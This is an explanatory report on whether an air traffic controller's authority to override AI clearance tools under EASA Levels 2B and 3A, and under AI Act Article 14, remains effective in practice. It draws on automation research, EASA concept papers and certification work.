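# Whether an air traffic controller's final authority stays meaningful under EASA Level 2B and 3A automation

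## What a controller does and what authority over automation means

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart while moving them toward their destinations without needless delay. People do this work with the help of software, and developers want the software to do more of it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts Europe's aviation safety rules, sorts AI systems by how much authority they leave to the human. At Level 2B, the AI decides and acts while a human supervises. At Level 3A, the human has limited authority and uses it when alerted. Final authority is the controller's standing right to reject, stop or replace what the AI proposes or does. Whether that right protects anyone depends on what a controller can do with it at the pace of live traffic, and therefore on what the job involves.

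### Sectors, clearances and time

Control centers divide the sky into sectors, which are blocks of airspace with fixed boundaries. Two controllers commonly share an en route sector, where aircraft cruise between airports. The tactical controller watches the radar and talks to the pilots. The planning controller works further ahead and agrees with neighboring sectors on where and at what level each aircraft will cross the boundary. A change of plan in one sector therefore usually affects others. For example, an aircraft that a controller keeps low to avoid another may reach the boundary at a level the neighboring sector did not agree to. Supervisors oversee several sectors at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight with a worked example on air traffic control, describes supervisors merging quiet sectors and splitting busy ones.

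The tactical controller acts through clearances, which are instructions or permissions to an aircraft, such as a heading, a speed or a flight level (an altitude in hundreds of feet). The controller usually speaks the clearance over a radio frequency shared by all aircraft in the sector, the pilot reads it back, and the aircraft then begins to turn or climb.

The main purpose of clearances is to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), trainees at NATS, the main British provider of air traffic control, learn to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft are in conflict if they will at some point have neither separation, and a loss of separation has occurred if they already have neither. NATS instructors also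 teach trainees to leave traffic in a state that would remain safe if the controller issued no further instruction. For example, if one flight needs to climb toward the level of another, the controller clears it to 1,000 feet below the other flight and leaves the rest of the climb for later. This habit gives a margin to anyone who has to take over the sector, and an automated system without it would remove that margin.

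The work happens on several timescales. Flow managers adjust routes and departure times before flights leave, so that no sector receives more traffic than its controllers can handle. The planning controller uses software that predicts traffic some 20 to 30 minutes ahead, and the tactical controller works minutes ahead. If these measures fail, the short-term conflict alert warns the controller of an imminent loss of separation, and TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, tells pilots to climb or descend in the last seconds before a possible collision. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute. Five minutes before meeting, they are 80 miles apart, and a small turn is enough to keep them separated. At the 5-mile separation minimum, they are about 19 seconds from meeting.

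### What the software does today

Carvell and colleagues state that no system in operation automates the controller's decisions. Current tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but do not suggest how to resolve them. EUROCONTROL, which runs the upper-airspace center at Maastricht, describes the same limit in its *ARGOS Factsheet*. Its future ARGOS system would show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best ones and, under certain conditions such as night traffic, execute them by itself. Other tools that advise on resolving conflicts are still in trials. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported one trial at the French civil aviation university ENAC, where eight controllers worked with an AI assistant in a test room.

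Carvell and colleagues' account of current operations deserves more weight than a recent one by Gaube and colleagues that conflicts with it. Gaube and colleagues list the recommendation of conflict-free trajectories among the AI components of air traffic control, as though controllers already used it, but they do so to illustrate a documentation template. Carvell's co-authors include a working controller and the manager of initial training at NATS.

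In the United States, AI has entered air traffic control through planning. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a system called SMART in September 2026 and had extended it to all 22 en route centers by November 12, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. SMART analyzes airline schedules, weather and airport capacity, predicts where traffic flows will interfere with each other, and recommends routes and departure times. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, according to the FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, and WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports that they keep final decision authority. "Humans will separate airplanes," the president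 of the controllers' union, Nick Daniels, said in April, as quoted in AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. That promise is easy to keep with a planning tool, because the controller working the traffic can still correct a poor plan. When a system issues clearances itself, an error can be corrected only if someone catches it in flight.

### Right, ability and responsibility

The phrase "final authority" combines the right to decide, the ability to intervene and responsibility for the outcome. Suppose an automated system clears an aircraft to climb through the level of another, and the controller notices 30 seconds before the two would come too close, while a pilot is talking on the frequency. She still has the right to countermand the clearance but almost no ability to do so. If the aircraft do come too close, she may still be held responsible because it happened in her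 sector.

Rules and procedures give controllers the right to intervene. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, controllers and supervisors may override or ignore a recommendation at once, and may switch off a system that malfunctions. Permission is only one part of the capability to intervene in their framework, which also requires skill, willingness, coordination with colleagues and situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the traffic is doing, what that means and what the traffic will do next.

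*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for options that only seem to let a person influence a system. Its clearest example is a broken stop button. The paper also notes that nobody may be able to reach an override that is open for only a split second.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Sterz and colleagues hold people morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, knew enough about their situation and had control over their own actions. By that standard, the controller with 30 seconds and a blocked frequency is not to blame for failing to countermand the clearance. They warn against reading their account as a legal one, and legal responsibility may well differ. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, a study of sharing traffic between controllers and automation, de Rooij and colleagues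 (2024) observe that legal and certification barriers to automated decisions leave the human with the ultimate responsibility. An organization can therefore assign responsibility to someone who lacks the means to fulfill it. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The finding is about people's sense of responsibility and does not settle who ought to bear it.

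### Bainbridge's argument

People feared long before current AI that someone left to supervise a machine would be unable to correct it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this fear. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. But manual skill fades without use, and operators take over when something is already wrong and they need to be better than average. They also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must step in at once can't do this and has to act on minimal information.

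Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The deeper difficulty is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, a person cannot check in real time that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and may lack the means to do even that.

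That last step may not hold for air traffic control. A controller can see that two aircraft will pass three miles apart at the same level without retracing a computer's reasoning, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one. However, de Rooij and colleagues argue that checking whether a proposed solution will work may take a controller as long an analysis as finding her own, or longer. It is also unclear whether the half-hour limit, which comes from displays with hardly any events, applies to a busy radar screen. Both points need evidence from controllers.

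Bainbridge concluded that an operator can take over manually if the process can run for several minutes while she works out what is happening. If failure takes only seconds, the process needs a reliable automatic response, and engineers should not build it if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Bainbridge gave an aircraft in flight as an example of something that must be stabilized because it cannot be shut down. Tactical control falls between the two cases because the time available ranges from minutes to seconds, depending on how early the controller notices the problem.

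The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who monitor a task that automation performs. It builds up slowly and becomes apparent when they suddenly have to act after a long quiet spell. De Rooij and colleagues also list boredom, abrupt peaks in workload and lower job satisfaction as effects. They note that controllers reported a loss of skill during the COVID-19 pandemic, when there was too little traffic to practise on. These are self-reports, but they suggest that lack of practice is enough to erode skill, whatever the reason for it.

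Automation bias can affect even a fully skilled controller. It is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the automation doesn't flag even when other evidence reveals them. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition in which the machine's output serves "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias grows as the system improves, because it is reasonable to give less attention to a tool that is nearly always right. After a long run without bad consequences, this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness. People also make the opposite error and override correct outputs, so a high override rate doesn't prove that supervision is good.

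### Four questions about an override

An override is effective if the controller can use it in time and get a better result than by leaving the AI alone. This definition leads to four questions about any system that proposes or issues clearances. If the answer to any of them is no, the override is not effective. The questions overlap with two published sets of conditions. Sterz and colleagues argue that, because oversight exists to reduce risk, an overseer needs causal power (the means to make a relevant difference), epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Gaube and colleagues build on this and set out practical preconditions for monitoring and intervention.

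| Question | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can the controller notice that something is wrong? | Epistemic access, self-control | Information is available, and the overseer detects it |
| Can the controller judge that another action is better? | Epistemic access | The overseer interprets the information correctly |
| Can the controller act in time? | Causal power | The intervention is feasible, and the overseer has the authority |
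| Can the controller handle the traffic taken back? | Causal power, epistemic access | The overseer has the skill, situation awareness and coordination |

To notice a problem, a controller has to receive some sign of it early enough to act on, and she has to be paying attention when it arrives. Sterz and colleagues count this attention as self-control. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, oversight fails even when the information is on the screen.

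To judge whether to cancel a clearance, the controller also needs to know roughly what will follow from each choice, though Sterz and colleagues do not ask for perfect knowledge. A clearance that looks odd may be wrong, or the system may have issued it to resolve a conflict she has not yet seen, and cancelling it could bring that conflict back.

The time a controller needs to act includes the radio call, the pilot's reply and the seconds before the aircraft changes course. High workload can use up the available time before the controller begins.

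The published conditions are least helpful on what happens after a controller takes traffic back from the automation. One can read them as met once the overseer has averted the immediate risk. But a controller's work is only starting at that point, because aircraft cannot stop and wait, and she may inherit a dozen of them in an arrangement she did not choose. Gaube and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they discuss handover, where a human takes over from an AI system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence. They treat situation awareness as a requirement for a safe handover.

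None of the four questions covers fitting intentions, because controllers can ordinarily be trusted to want their aircraft kept apart. But Sterz and colleagues mention the risk that people who must file a report after each override will let a doubtful output stand.

How effective oversight must be is still an open question. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, and they set no threshold. Gaube and colleagues write that oversight is almost never infeasible in air traffic control, and they point to backup systems with just enough function to let every aircraft land. That record is reassuring, but controllers achieved it while choosing the clearances themselves, and they already had the traffic picture in their heads when the equipment failed.

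## How EASA's levels divide authority between controller and AI

EASA develops its levels in concept papers, where it works out what it will expect of AI systems before it writes binding rules. Issue 02, published in March 2024, defines Levels 2B and 3A. The issue's detailed guidance covers only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA left Level 3 for later. A developer can use the paper to prepare an application, but it has no legal force.

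### From four functions to six levels

The levels are based on a model of automation, published by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues in 2000, that divides the handling of information into four functions a machine can take over. Information acquisition means sensing and registering data, as radar does. Information analysis covers memory and inference, such as predicting where two aircraft will be in ten minutes. Decision-making means choosing among options, and action implementation means carrying out the choice. A system can automate each function to a different degree. Today's conflict detection tools automate only acquisition and analysis.

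EASA separates automation that supports a person in a function from automation that performs the function by itself. It then sorts automatic decisions and actions into four categories, according to what a human can still do about them:

- Directed: the human can actively monitor the AI, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. EASA counts this as full authority for the human.
- Supervised: the human can actively monitor the AI and intervene in every action, but the AI takes some decisions and carries out some actions in relative independence. Human and AI maintain a shared situation awareness. The human has partial authority.
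- Safeguarded: the human oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security makes it necessary, upon alerting. The human has limited authority.
- Non-supervised: no human end user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the AI.

These categories correspond to Levels 2A, 2B, 3A and 3B. At Level 1, which is below them, the human has full authority and the AI decides nothing. The AI supports people with information at Level 1A and with decisions at Level 1B.

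### What final authority means at 2B and 3A

EASA defines authority as the ability of either the human or the AI to decide "without the need for approval from the other member". By that definition, a tool that turns an aircraft without the controller's approval has authority, even if she can turn the aircraft back a moment later. This differs from a controller's final authority, which is the power to make the last decision, whoever acts first. At Level 2B she can still make the last decision on every clearance, but the AI does not need her approval for all of them, so what remains of her final authority is an override.

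At Level 3A, the controller can override the AI in fewer situations. Suppose the AI sends a flight on a safe detour of 40 miles that the controller considers pointless. Read literally, the definition does not let her cancel it, because safety does not require it and no alert has sounded. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes 3A less restrictively, with the supervising human able to override when necessary for safety or security, and does not mention an alert. Issue 02 also allows the human to revert to partial or full authority, depending on events and on the concept of operations, the document in which a developer describes how people will use the system. A control center could therefore write procedures that let her take flights back more freely.

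Level 3B has no override. Guillaume Soudain of EASA told Aviation Week that none of the levels will "fully escape human oversight", but his reason was that people must oversee the design phase. A design review can prevent bad clearances in general, but no one can use it to stop a particular one.

### How a system gets its level

The developer proposes and justifies a level, and has to assume the higher one when in doubt. The human's ability to intervene separates Level 2 from Level 3. For both 2A and 2B, EASA calls the human's ability to intervene in every decision "and/or" every action a "strong prerequisite". At Level 3A, the human can override only where safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

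EASA's definition of directed automation (2A) includes cross-checking every decision, but its definition of supervised automation (2B) does not. A controller at 2B may therefore be able to cancel any clearance without having examined the decision behind it. EASA distinguishes 2B as the level at which the AI takes over some authority, shares situation awareness with the human and can readjust the division of tasks in real time. Its example is a virtual co-pilot that discusses strategy with the pilot in ordinary language.

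A system's highest capability determines its level, which stays the same whatever the system is doing. EASA contrasts this with automation schemes in which the level changes between phases of an operation or after a partial failure. The developer has to rate the system by the high-level tasks it shares with people, not by its individual small functions. Otherwise, a component that estimates climb rates inside a conflict detector might count as unsupervised AI just because no controller watches it.

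Two further rules limit what can be inferred about a control room from the AI level. Under Issue 02, only systems with a machine-learning model get a level. If conventional code issued clearances on its own, the controller would face the same problem of overriding it in time, but the system would have no AI level. EASA also restricts how critical the AI may be, whatever its level. For ground systems, it will initially accept no AI component that includes items at the two most demanding software assurance levels, because experience is scarce and some means of demonstrating compliance do not exist yet. Depending on the safety assessment, this could keep a tool that issues clearances out of service even if the controller had full authority over it.

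### One tool at five levels

Suppose two aircraft at the same flight level are on crossing routes and will pass three miles apart in eight minutes. An AI tool finds that a ten-degree right turn for one of them would resolve the conflict. The following table shows how a developer might configure the tool at each level. The configurations illustrate EASA's definitions and do not describe any existing product. "Data link" means a text message to the cockpit.

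| Level | Human authority | What the tool does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Full | Shows the turn and a descent as options | Chooses one and speaks the clearance |
| 2A | Full | Selects the turn and sends it by data link | Can check every decision and stop or reverse every clearance |
| 2B | Partial | Resolves routine conflicts, shows what it has done and passes difficult ones to her | Works some flights, monitors the others and can intervene in every clearance |
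| 3A | Limited, upon alerting | Runs the sector and raises an alarm when it finds no safe solution | Oversees several sectors and overrides when alerted |
| 3B | Not applicable | Runs the sector | Takes no part |

The human has full authority at both 1B and 2A, but doing nothing has opposite effects. If the controller is busy with another flight, at 1B the conflict remains and the tool keeps showing it, while at 2A the tool sends a clearance and the aircraft turns. Her full authority has become a veto, which is harder to exercise than a choice because she has to notice that there is something to veto. A developer could soften the change by holding each clearance on the screen for, say, 30 seconds before sending it, but the definition of Level 2A doesn't require this.

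A small design change can make the level uncertain. Suppose the controller picks the turn and clicks on it, and the tool then sends the clearance. EASA notes in one place that Level 1 systems may carry out actions automatically, but elsewhere it counts automatic execution as Level 2A even when the human made the decision. Under the rule for doubtful cases, the tool would be 2A, although the controller has approved every clearance herself and is better placed than a colleague who can only veto.

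### The time it takes to check every decision

Whether a controller can cross-check every decision depends first on how many there are. If an AI issues N clearances an hour and each takes t seconds to check, checking takes up N × t / 3600 of her time. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Clearances per hour | 5 seconds each | 10 seconds each | 20 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
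| 120 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 240 | 33% | 67% | 133% |

If each check takes 20 seconds, a controller who checks 120 clearances an hour spends 40 minutes of that hour checking. Checking 240 would take 80 minutes, so she could not check them all. She can check at most 180 an hour, and only if she does nothing else. If radio calls and coordination with neighboring sectors take half her time, the limit falls to 90.

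Averages also hide the bunching of traffic, which can make checks too late to be useful even when the controller has time to do them all. If clearances arrive at random and she checks them one at a time, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of ρt / (2(1 − ρ)) before she starts each check, where ρ is the share of time from the table. At 120 clearances an hour and 20 seconds each, the average wait is 20 seconds, so she finishes checking about 40 seconds after the clearance. At 162 an hour, she is busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 90 seconds, in which two airliners flying head-on can close by 24 miles.

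If a controller falls behind at level 1B, clearances go out late because each one waits for her, and a long enough delay leaves a conflict unresolved. At 2A and above, clearances go out unchecked. This problem undermines the 2A label most. A controller who receives 240 clearances an hour and needs 20 seconds to check each one would need 80 minutes to check them all. She cannot cross-check every decision, so a system that works at that pace does not fit EASA's definition of directed automation.

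The calculation is less of a problem for Level 2B, which requires only that the controller can intervene in every action. She may be able to stop any one of 240 clearances without having time to examine them all, but she has to know which one to stop. If half her time is free and she picks clearances at random, she can check 90 of the 240, and the probability that she misses a faulty one is more than 60%. If the display instead highlights the ten most unusual clearances each hour, checking them takes 200 seconds, less than 6% of her time. She then relies on the software to identify its own doubtful decisions, much as a controller at 3A relies on an alert.

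On a strict reading of the boundary rule, a system fails the prerequisite for Level 2 and belongs at Level 3 if traffic moves too fast for the controller to be able to intervene in every decision or action. Giving her a cancel button for every clearance would not be enough to make it a 2B system.

The checking time is the least certain input. It could be far below 20 seconds if the display shows the predicted paths and the controller only has to see that they stay apart, or longer than 20 seconds if she has to work through the problem herself. Only measurements with real controllers can establish the time, and it may differ between quiet and busy traffic even for the same system.

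### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on June 3, 2026, and asked for comments by August 12. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the new issue extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge. The levels would therefore cover more clearance-issuing systems than they do under Issue 02.

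According to the announcement, the human in Level 3 operations "may be either remotely present, or not present". Issue 02 distinguished 3A from 3B only by whether a human was in the loop at all, and EASA said it would refine this boundary later. Remote presence is easy to picture for a drone operator or a pilot on the ground, but controllers are always remote from the aircraft. For them the phrase presumably means being away from the sector's working position or looking after several sectors from one desk. Either way, a controller responding to an alert would start with less knowledge of the traffic than one who had been watching it.

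In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels, one more than in Issue 02. The new level, Level 0, covers AI that gathers and analyzes information without direct user contact or any link to decisions. Its addition changes little for controllers. EASA describes Level 3 as automated operation with limited or no human intervention in real time, which fits the earlier definitions of 3A and 3B.

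*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of the proposal, goes further than EASA's own short descriptions and gives the AI full authority throughout Level 3. In its account, the human is still predominantly responsible at 2B, but at 3A safeguards the AI from a distance and can step in when alerted. The post also describes two new forms of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only upon an alert, and in delegated oversight, an independent system emulates a watchful human. The post is a secondhand summary, but if it is accurate, calling the controller at 3A the final authority would contradict the classification, because the AI would hold that authority and she could intervene only as an exception.

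In September EASA was still calling Issue 03 "proposed", and binding rules were further from completion. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet answered comments on its first rule proposal, which covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. A second proposal is meant to adapt those general rules to individual fields of aviation. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects to approve Level 2 and 3A systems no earlier than 2035 and Level 3B systems in 2050. These dates are secondhand, and the pace of AI development may well change them.

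SESAR, the European research program for air traffic management, is working toward the same kind of automation. It calls the controller's roles "supervisor" and "safeguarder", terms that match EASA's supervised and safeguarded categories at Levels 2B and 3A. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues note in *HUCAN* that increased automation is one of the main ways SESAR's 2025 master plan is supposed to reach its goals. Institutional pressure to move controllers into these roles is therefore strong, which makes it more important to know whether people can perform them.

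### Objections to the levels

The most serious objection to using the levels as a measure of safety is that a developer can give a controller permission to stop every clearance without giving her the time or information to do it well. EASA's definitions include the human's "capability" to monitor and "ability" to intervene, so the agency evidently means more than permission. But the classification sets no time limit or success rate and requires no test with controllers. The developer can propose Level 2B based on what the design is supposed to allow.

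EASA would answer that the level is only one part of an application. The developer must also describe how the human and AI divide the tasks, which operational scenarios they will face (including ones where the AI performs badly) and what training users need. User representatives should take part in design and validation. EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a good defence of the approval process, but EASA would also be conceding that the 2B label alone is not evidence that the override works.

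Level 3A's dependence on alerts is a harder problem, because an AI that has misjudged a conflict may not raise an alarm, and the controller would then not know to step in. EASA asks developers to detect when a system receives data outside the conditions it was designed for, and expects alerts and procedures for when that happens. A separate monitor, such as the short-term conflict alert, can catch some of the remaining errors because it does not depend on the AI's judgment. However, it sounds late, and the controller would first have to work out the AI's plan. The override at 3A would be useful only if an independent alert came minutes ahead and was right often enough that controllers didn't learn to dismiss it.

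EASA gives a system one fixed level based on its most autonomous mode, even if that mode runs for only part of a shift. EUROCONTROL's planned ARGOS system, for example, would act by itself only in conditions such as night traffic, but it would keep the same level all day. EASA does this deliberately because it uses the level to decide how much evidence a developer must provide, and rating a system by its highest capability is the cautious choice for that purpose. The level is less useful to the controller because it does not show who has authority over a given flight at a given moment. At 2B, this can change within minutes as the human and AI redistribute tasks, so the controller needs to see on her screen who currently has authority.

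Some researchers reject levels of automation altogether. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, listed as a myth the belief that autonomy comes in levels that can usefully guide development. In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that human factors research might do better to abandon levels as a basis for design, and Kaber questioned the assumptions behind such frameworks. Part of this criticism applies to EASA. Parasuraman's model rated the degree of automation separately for each of the four functions, whereas EASA gives a system a single rank. Two tools at 2B could therefore differ greatly in how much of the analysis they show the controller, and that difference may matter more for her ability to override than the difference between 2A and 2B. EASA can reply that it claims little more for the scheme than a common reference for all fields of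 aviation, and a regulator does need some way to decide which systems deserve closer scrutiny.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has the opposite worry, that the levels give AI too much authority. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-making authority and warned against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical settings. It included air traffic control among the areas where AI must meet the same standards as any other system. Read literally, this position would exclude 2B and 3A, and probably 2A as well, because the AI decides there too. EASA's safeguard is the initial limit on how critical an AI system may be. The association's demand would keep the controller's approval as a condition for every clearance, which is valuable because a proposal she hasn't attended to would then have no effect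 on traffic. But a controller who faces a long queue of proposals may approve them on trust, without making the decisions herself.

### Certification and the human part of the system

A system can also fail to protect anyone without any part of it breaking. Suppose the AI issues a poor clearance that its specification tolerates, the alarm sounds on time, the controller reacts at a normal speed and the aircraft still come too close. Conventional safety assessment handles such cases badly, according to *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, 2024), which examines ARP4761, a standard method for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. Engineers use it mainly to look for functional failures, with tools such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of faults. Lanzi and colleagues argue that these tools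 cope poorly with human performance, feedback and changing situations. They expect the problem to grow as authority shifts to AI and the human's role in the loop diminishes, which also affects responsibility and liability.

Their work was part of HUCAN, a project on certifying advanced automation. It ran from September 2023 to February 2026 with just under €1 million of EU money, according to SESAR's *HUCAN*. The project team concluded that certification should continue throughout a system's life and scale with its level of automation. The team also wanted to assess people, procedures and software together. EASA's fixed label cannot do all of this, but the approach is compatible with the label because it uses the level of automation as one input to the assessment.

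Lanzi and colleagues propose a seven-step assessment cycle. The assessors first set objectives and criteria, then describe the whole system with its people and procedures, and then list the conditions that can vary. These include ordinary conditions, such as transmission delays and typical human reaction times, as well as rare failures and extreme weather. The assessors build critical scenarios from these conditions, assess each scenario, and weigh the combined results. Where the uncertainty is too great, they improve their data or methods.

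For the conflict tool at Level 3A, the assessors could combine a late alert, a busy radio frequency and a controller who has just been dealing with another sector, then estimate how often she could still separate the aircraft. If the result were unacceptable, the developer would have to change the design, for instance by sending the alert earlier or giving her fewer sectors. This would assess the override directly, which classification alone does not do.

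One weakness is that some of the evidence comes late. HUCAN's toolbox contains 15 methods and matches many of them to human readiness levels, which rate how ready a technology is for its users. Computer models that simulate people and machines are available from level 2, and usability tests from level 3. Human-in-the-loop simulations, in which real controllers would work the traffic in real time, start at level 5. By then a developer may already have settled how the AI and the controller share authority, and acting on a poor result would be expensive. Lanzi and colleagues warn that late attention to certification can force costly redesigns or cause a project to fail, and they say their framework still needs to be applied to multiple use cases.

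## What European rules require of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. These duties apply to aviation indirectly, through rules that EASA is still writing. Until it finishes, its concept papers are the best guide to what it will expect from developers. Most of the duties are to provide a function or a document. Very little in them would require anyone to find out how often a controller catches a bad clearance in time.

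### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest demands on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 27, 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and context. A developer can build them into the product or specify them for the organization that uses it. For example, a control center might receive both a display that highlights unusual clearances and a limit on how many sectors one controller may supervise.

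The article then lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The controller must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Specific knowledge helps her do this, such as knowing that a tool predicts climbs badly for one type of aircraft, or that its training data contained few flights diverting around thunderstorms. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not help her decide which of 120 clearances in an hour to check again.

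The controller must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust reliable tools. Awareness is a weak remedy, because a controller who knows about the bias may still spend two seconds checking a clearance that needs 20. A training course could satisfy this duty, because the article sets no limit on how much over-reliance may remain.

The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, using whatever explanation tools are available. An air traffic controller therefore needs to see which conflict a clearance resolves, because otherwise they can't tell whether cancelling the clearance would bring the conflict back.

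Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This is broader than the authority at Level 3A, where the controller overrides selected decisions for safety when alerted. If Article 14 applied directly, the developer of a 3A system would have to argue that a narrower override is appropriate and proportionate. Reversal also has limits in air traffic control. A controller can cancel a turn, but the aircraft has already moved, and turning it back may create a new conflict.

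Finally, the overseer must be able to intervene or to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. When a tool that issues clearances stops, aircraft keep flying on their last clearances, so the traffic is safe only if those clearances keep them apart until somebody takes over. NATS instructors teach trainees to leave this margin. If a tool issues clearances without it, stopping the tool could leave the traffic unsafe even if the stop button works.

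Article 14 does not list the ability to handle the traffic after intervening. The word "effectively" could imply it, since oversight that leaves the controller overloaded is hardly effective. But a developer could also read the article's five points as the whole duty. The technical standards that might have settled this are late.

The Act goes much further for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The same rule would be unworkable in air traffic control at 240 clearances an hour, but it shows that lawmakers knew how to require a human decision where they wanted one, while elsewhere they required only that a person be able to intervene.

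### How Article 14 reaches aviation

The AI Act leaves aviation mostly to aviation law. Its *Article 108* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety. When the Commission adopts aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. This duty falls on the Commission, so a developer who ignores automation bias does not breach Article 108, and breaks an aviation rule only if one has been adopted that covers it.

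"Take into account" is also weaker than "apply". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the Commission should respect the technical and regulatory specifics of civil aviation and leave its existing certification bodies and procedures alone. This gives EASA room to adapt Article 14 to traffic that cannot stop, but also to weaken it.

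The Digital Omnibus also changed the dates. Article 108 has applied since July 27, 2026. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. It now applies from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Neither date is a deadline for aviation rules. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to have new AI requirements for machinery in application by August 2, 2028. For sectoral laws in general, a recital states only that they will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

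The European Union also extended the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, two of which (Articles 50 and 53) are in its part on air traffic controllers. This less visible amendment may matter more to controllers. EASA had already listed the regulations on controller licensing and air traffic services among those it intends to amend. Equipment rules can require a cancel button, and licensing rules could require proof that controllers can use it, for example by testing whether they can take over a full sector from the automation.

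All of this depends on whether a tool is a "safety component", which the Digital Omnibus redefined. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The developer determines the intended purpose, and functions that serve only efficiency, convenience or automation do not count as safety functions. A tool that issues clearances would qualify whatever its intended purpose, because a wrong clearance can put two aircraft on a collision course. It is less clear whether a tool that proposes shorter routes for a controller to approve would qualify. Its developer could say that it saves fuel and that the controller keeps the aircraft apart. But if the controller approves most proposals without fully checking them, the tool's failures also endanger people. Whether the tool qualifies therefore depends on how well the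 human check works, which the oversight duties are supposed to ensure.

### EASA's proposal for Levels 1 and 2

EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and, according to EASA, responds to the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal therefore doesn't cover Level 3A, where the controller's authority is weakest.

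The second proposal, linking this framework to the rules for each field of aviation, was due in 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace. Until that link exists, the specifications do not affect the regulations a control center works under. EASA's list of recent work in September 2026 included the first proposal, but no second proposal or final decision.

The agency told Halldale that explainability and human-centered design are the key elements, because they let operators understand a system's limitations and "safely intervene when necessary". This largely overlaps with Article 14's points on limits, interpretation and override. A controller who cancels a clearance and thereby creates a second conflict has intervened, but not safely, so a demanding reading of "safely" would require the developer to show what happens after the override.

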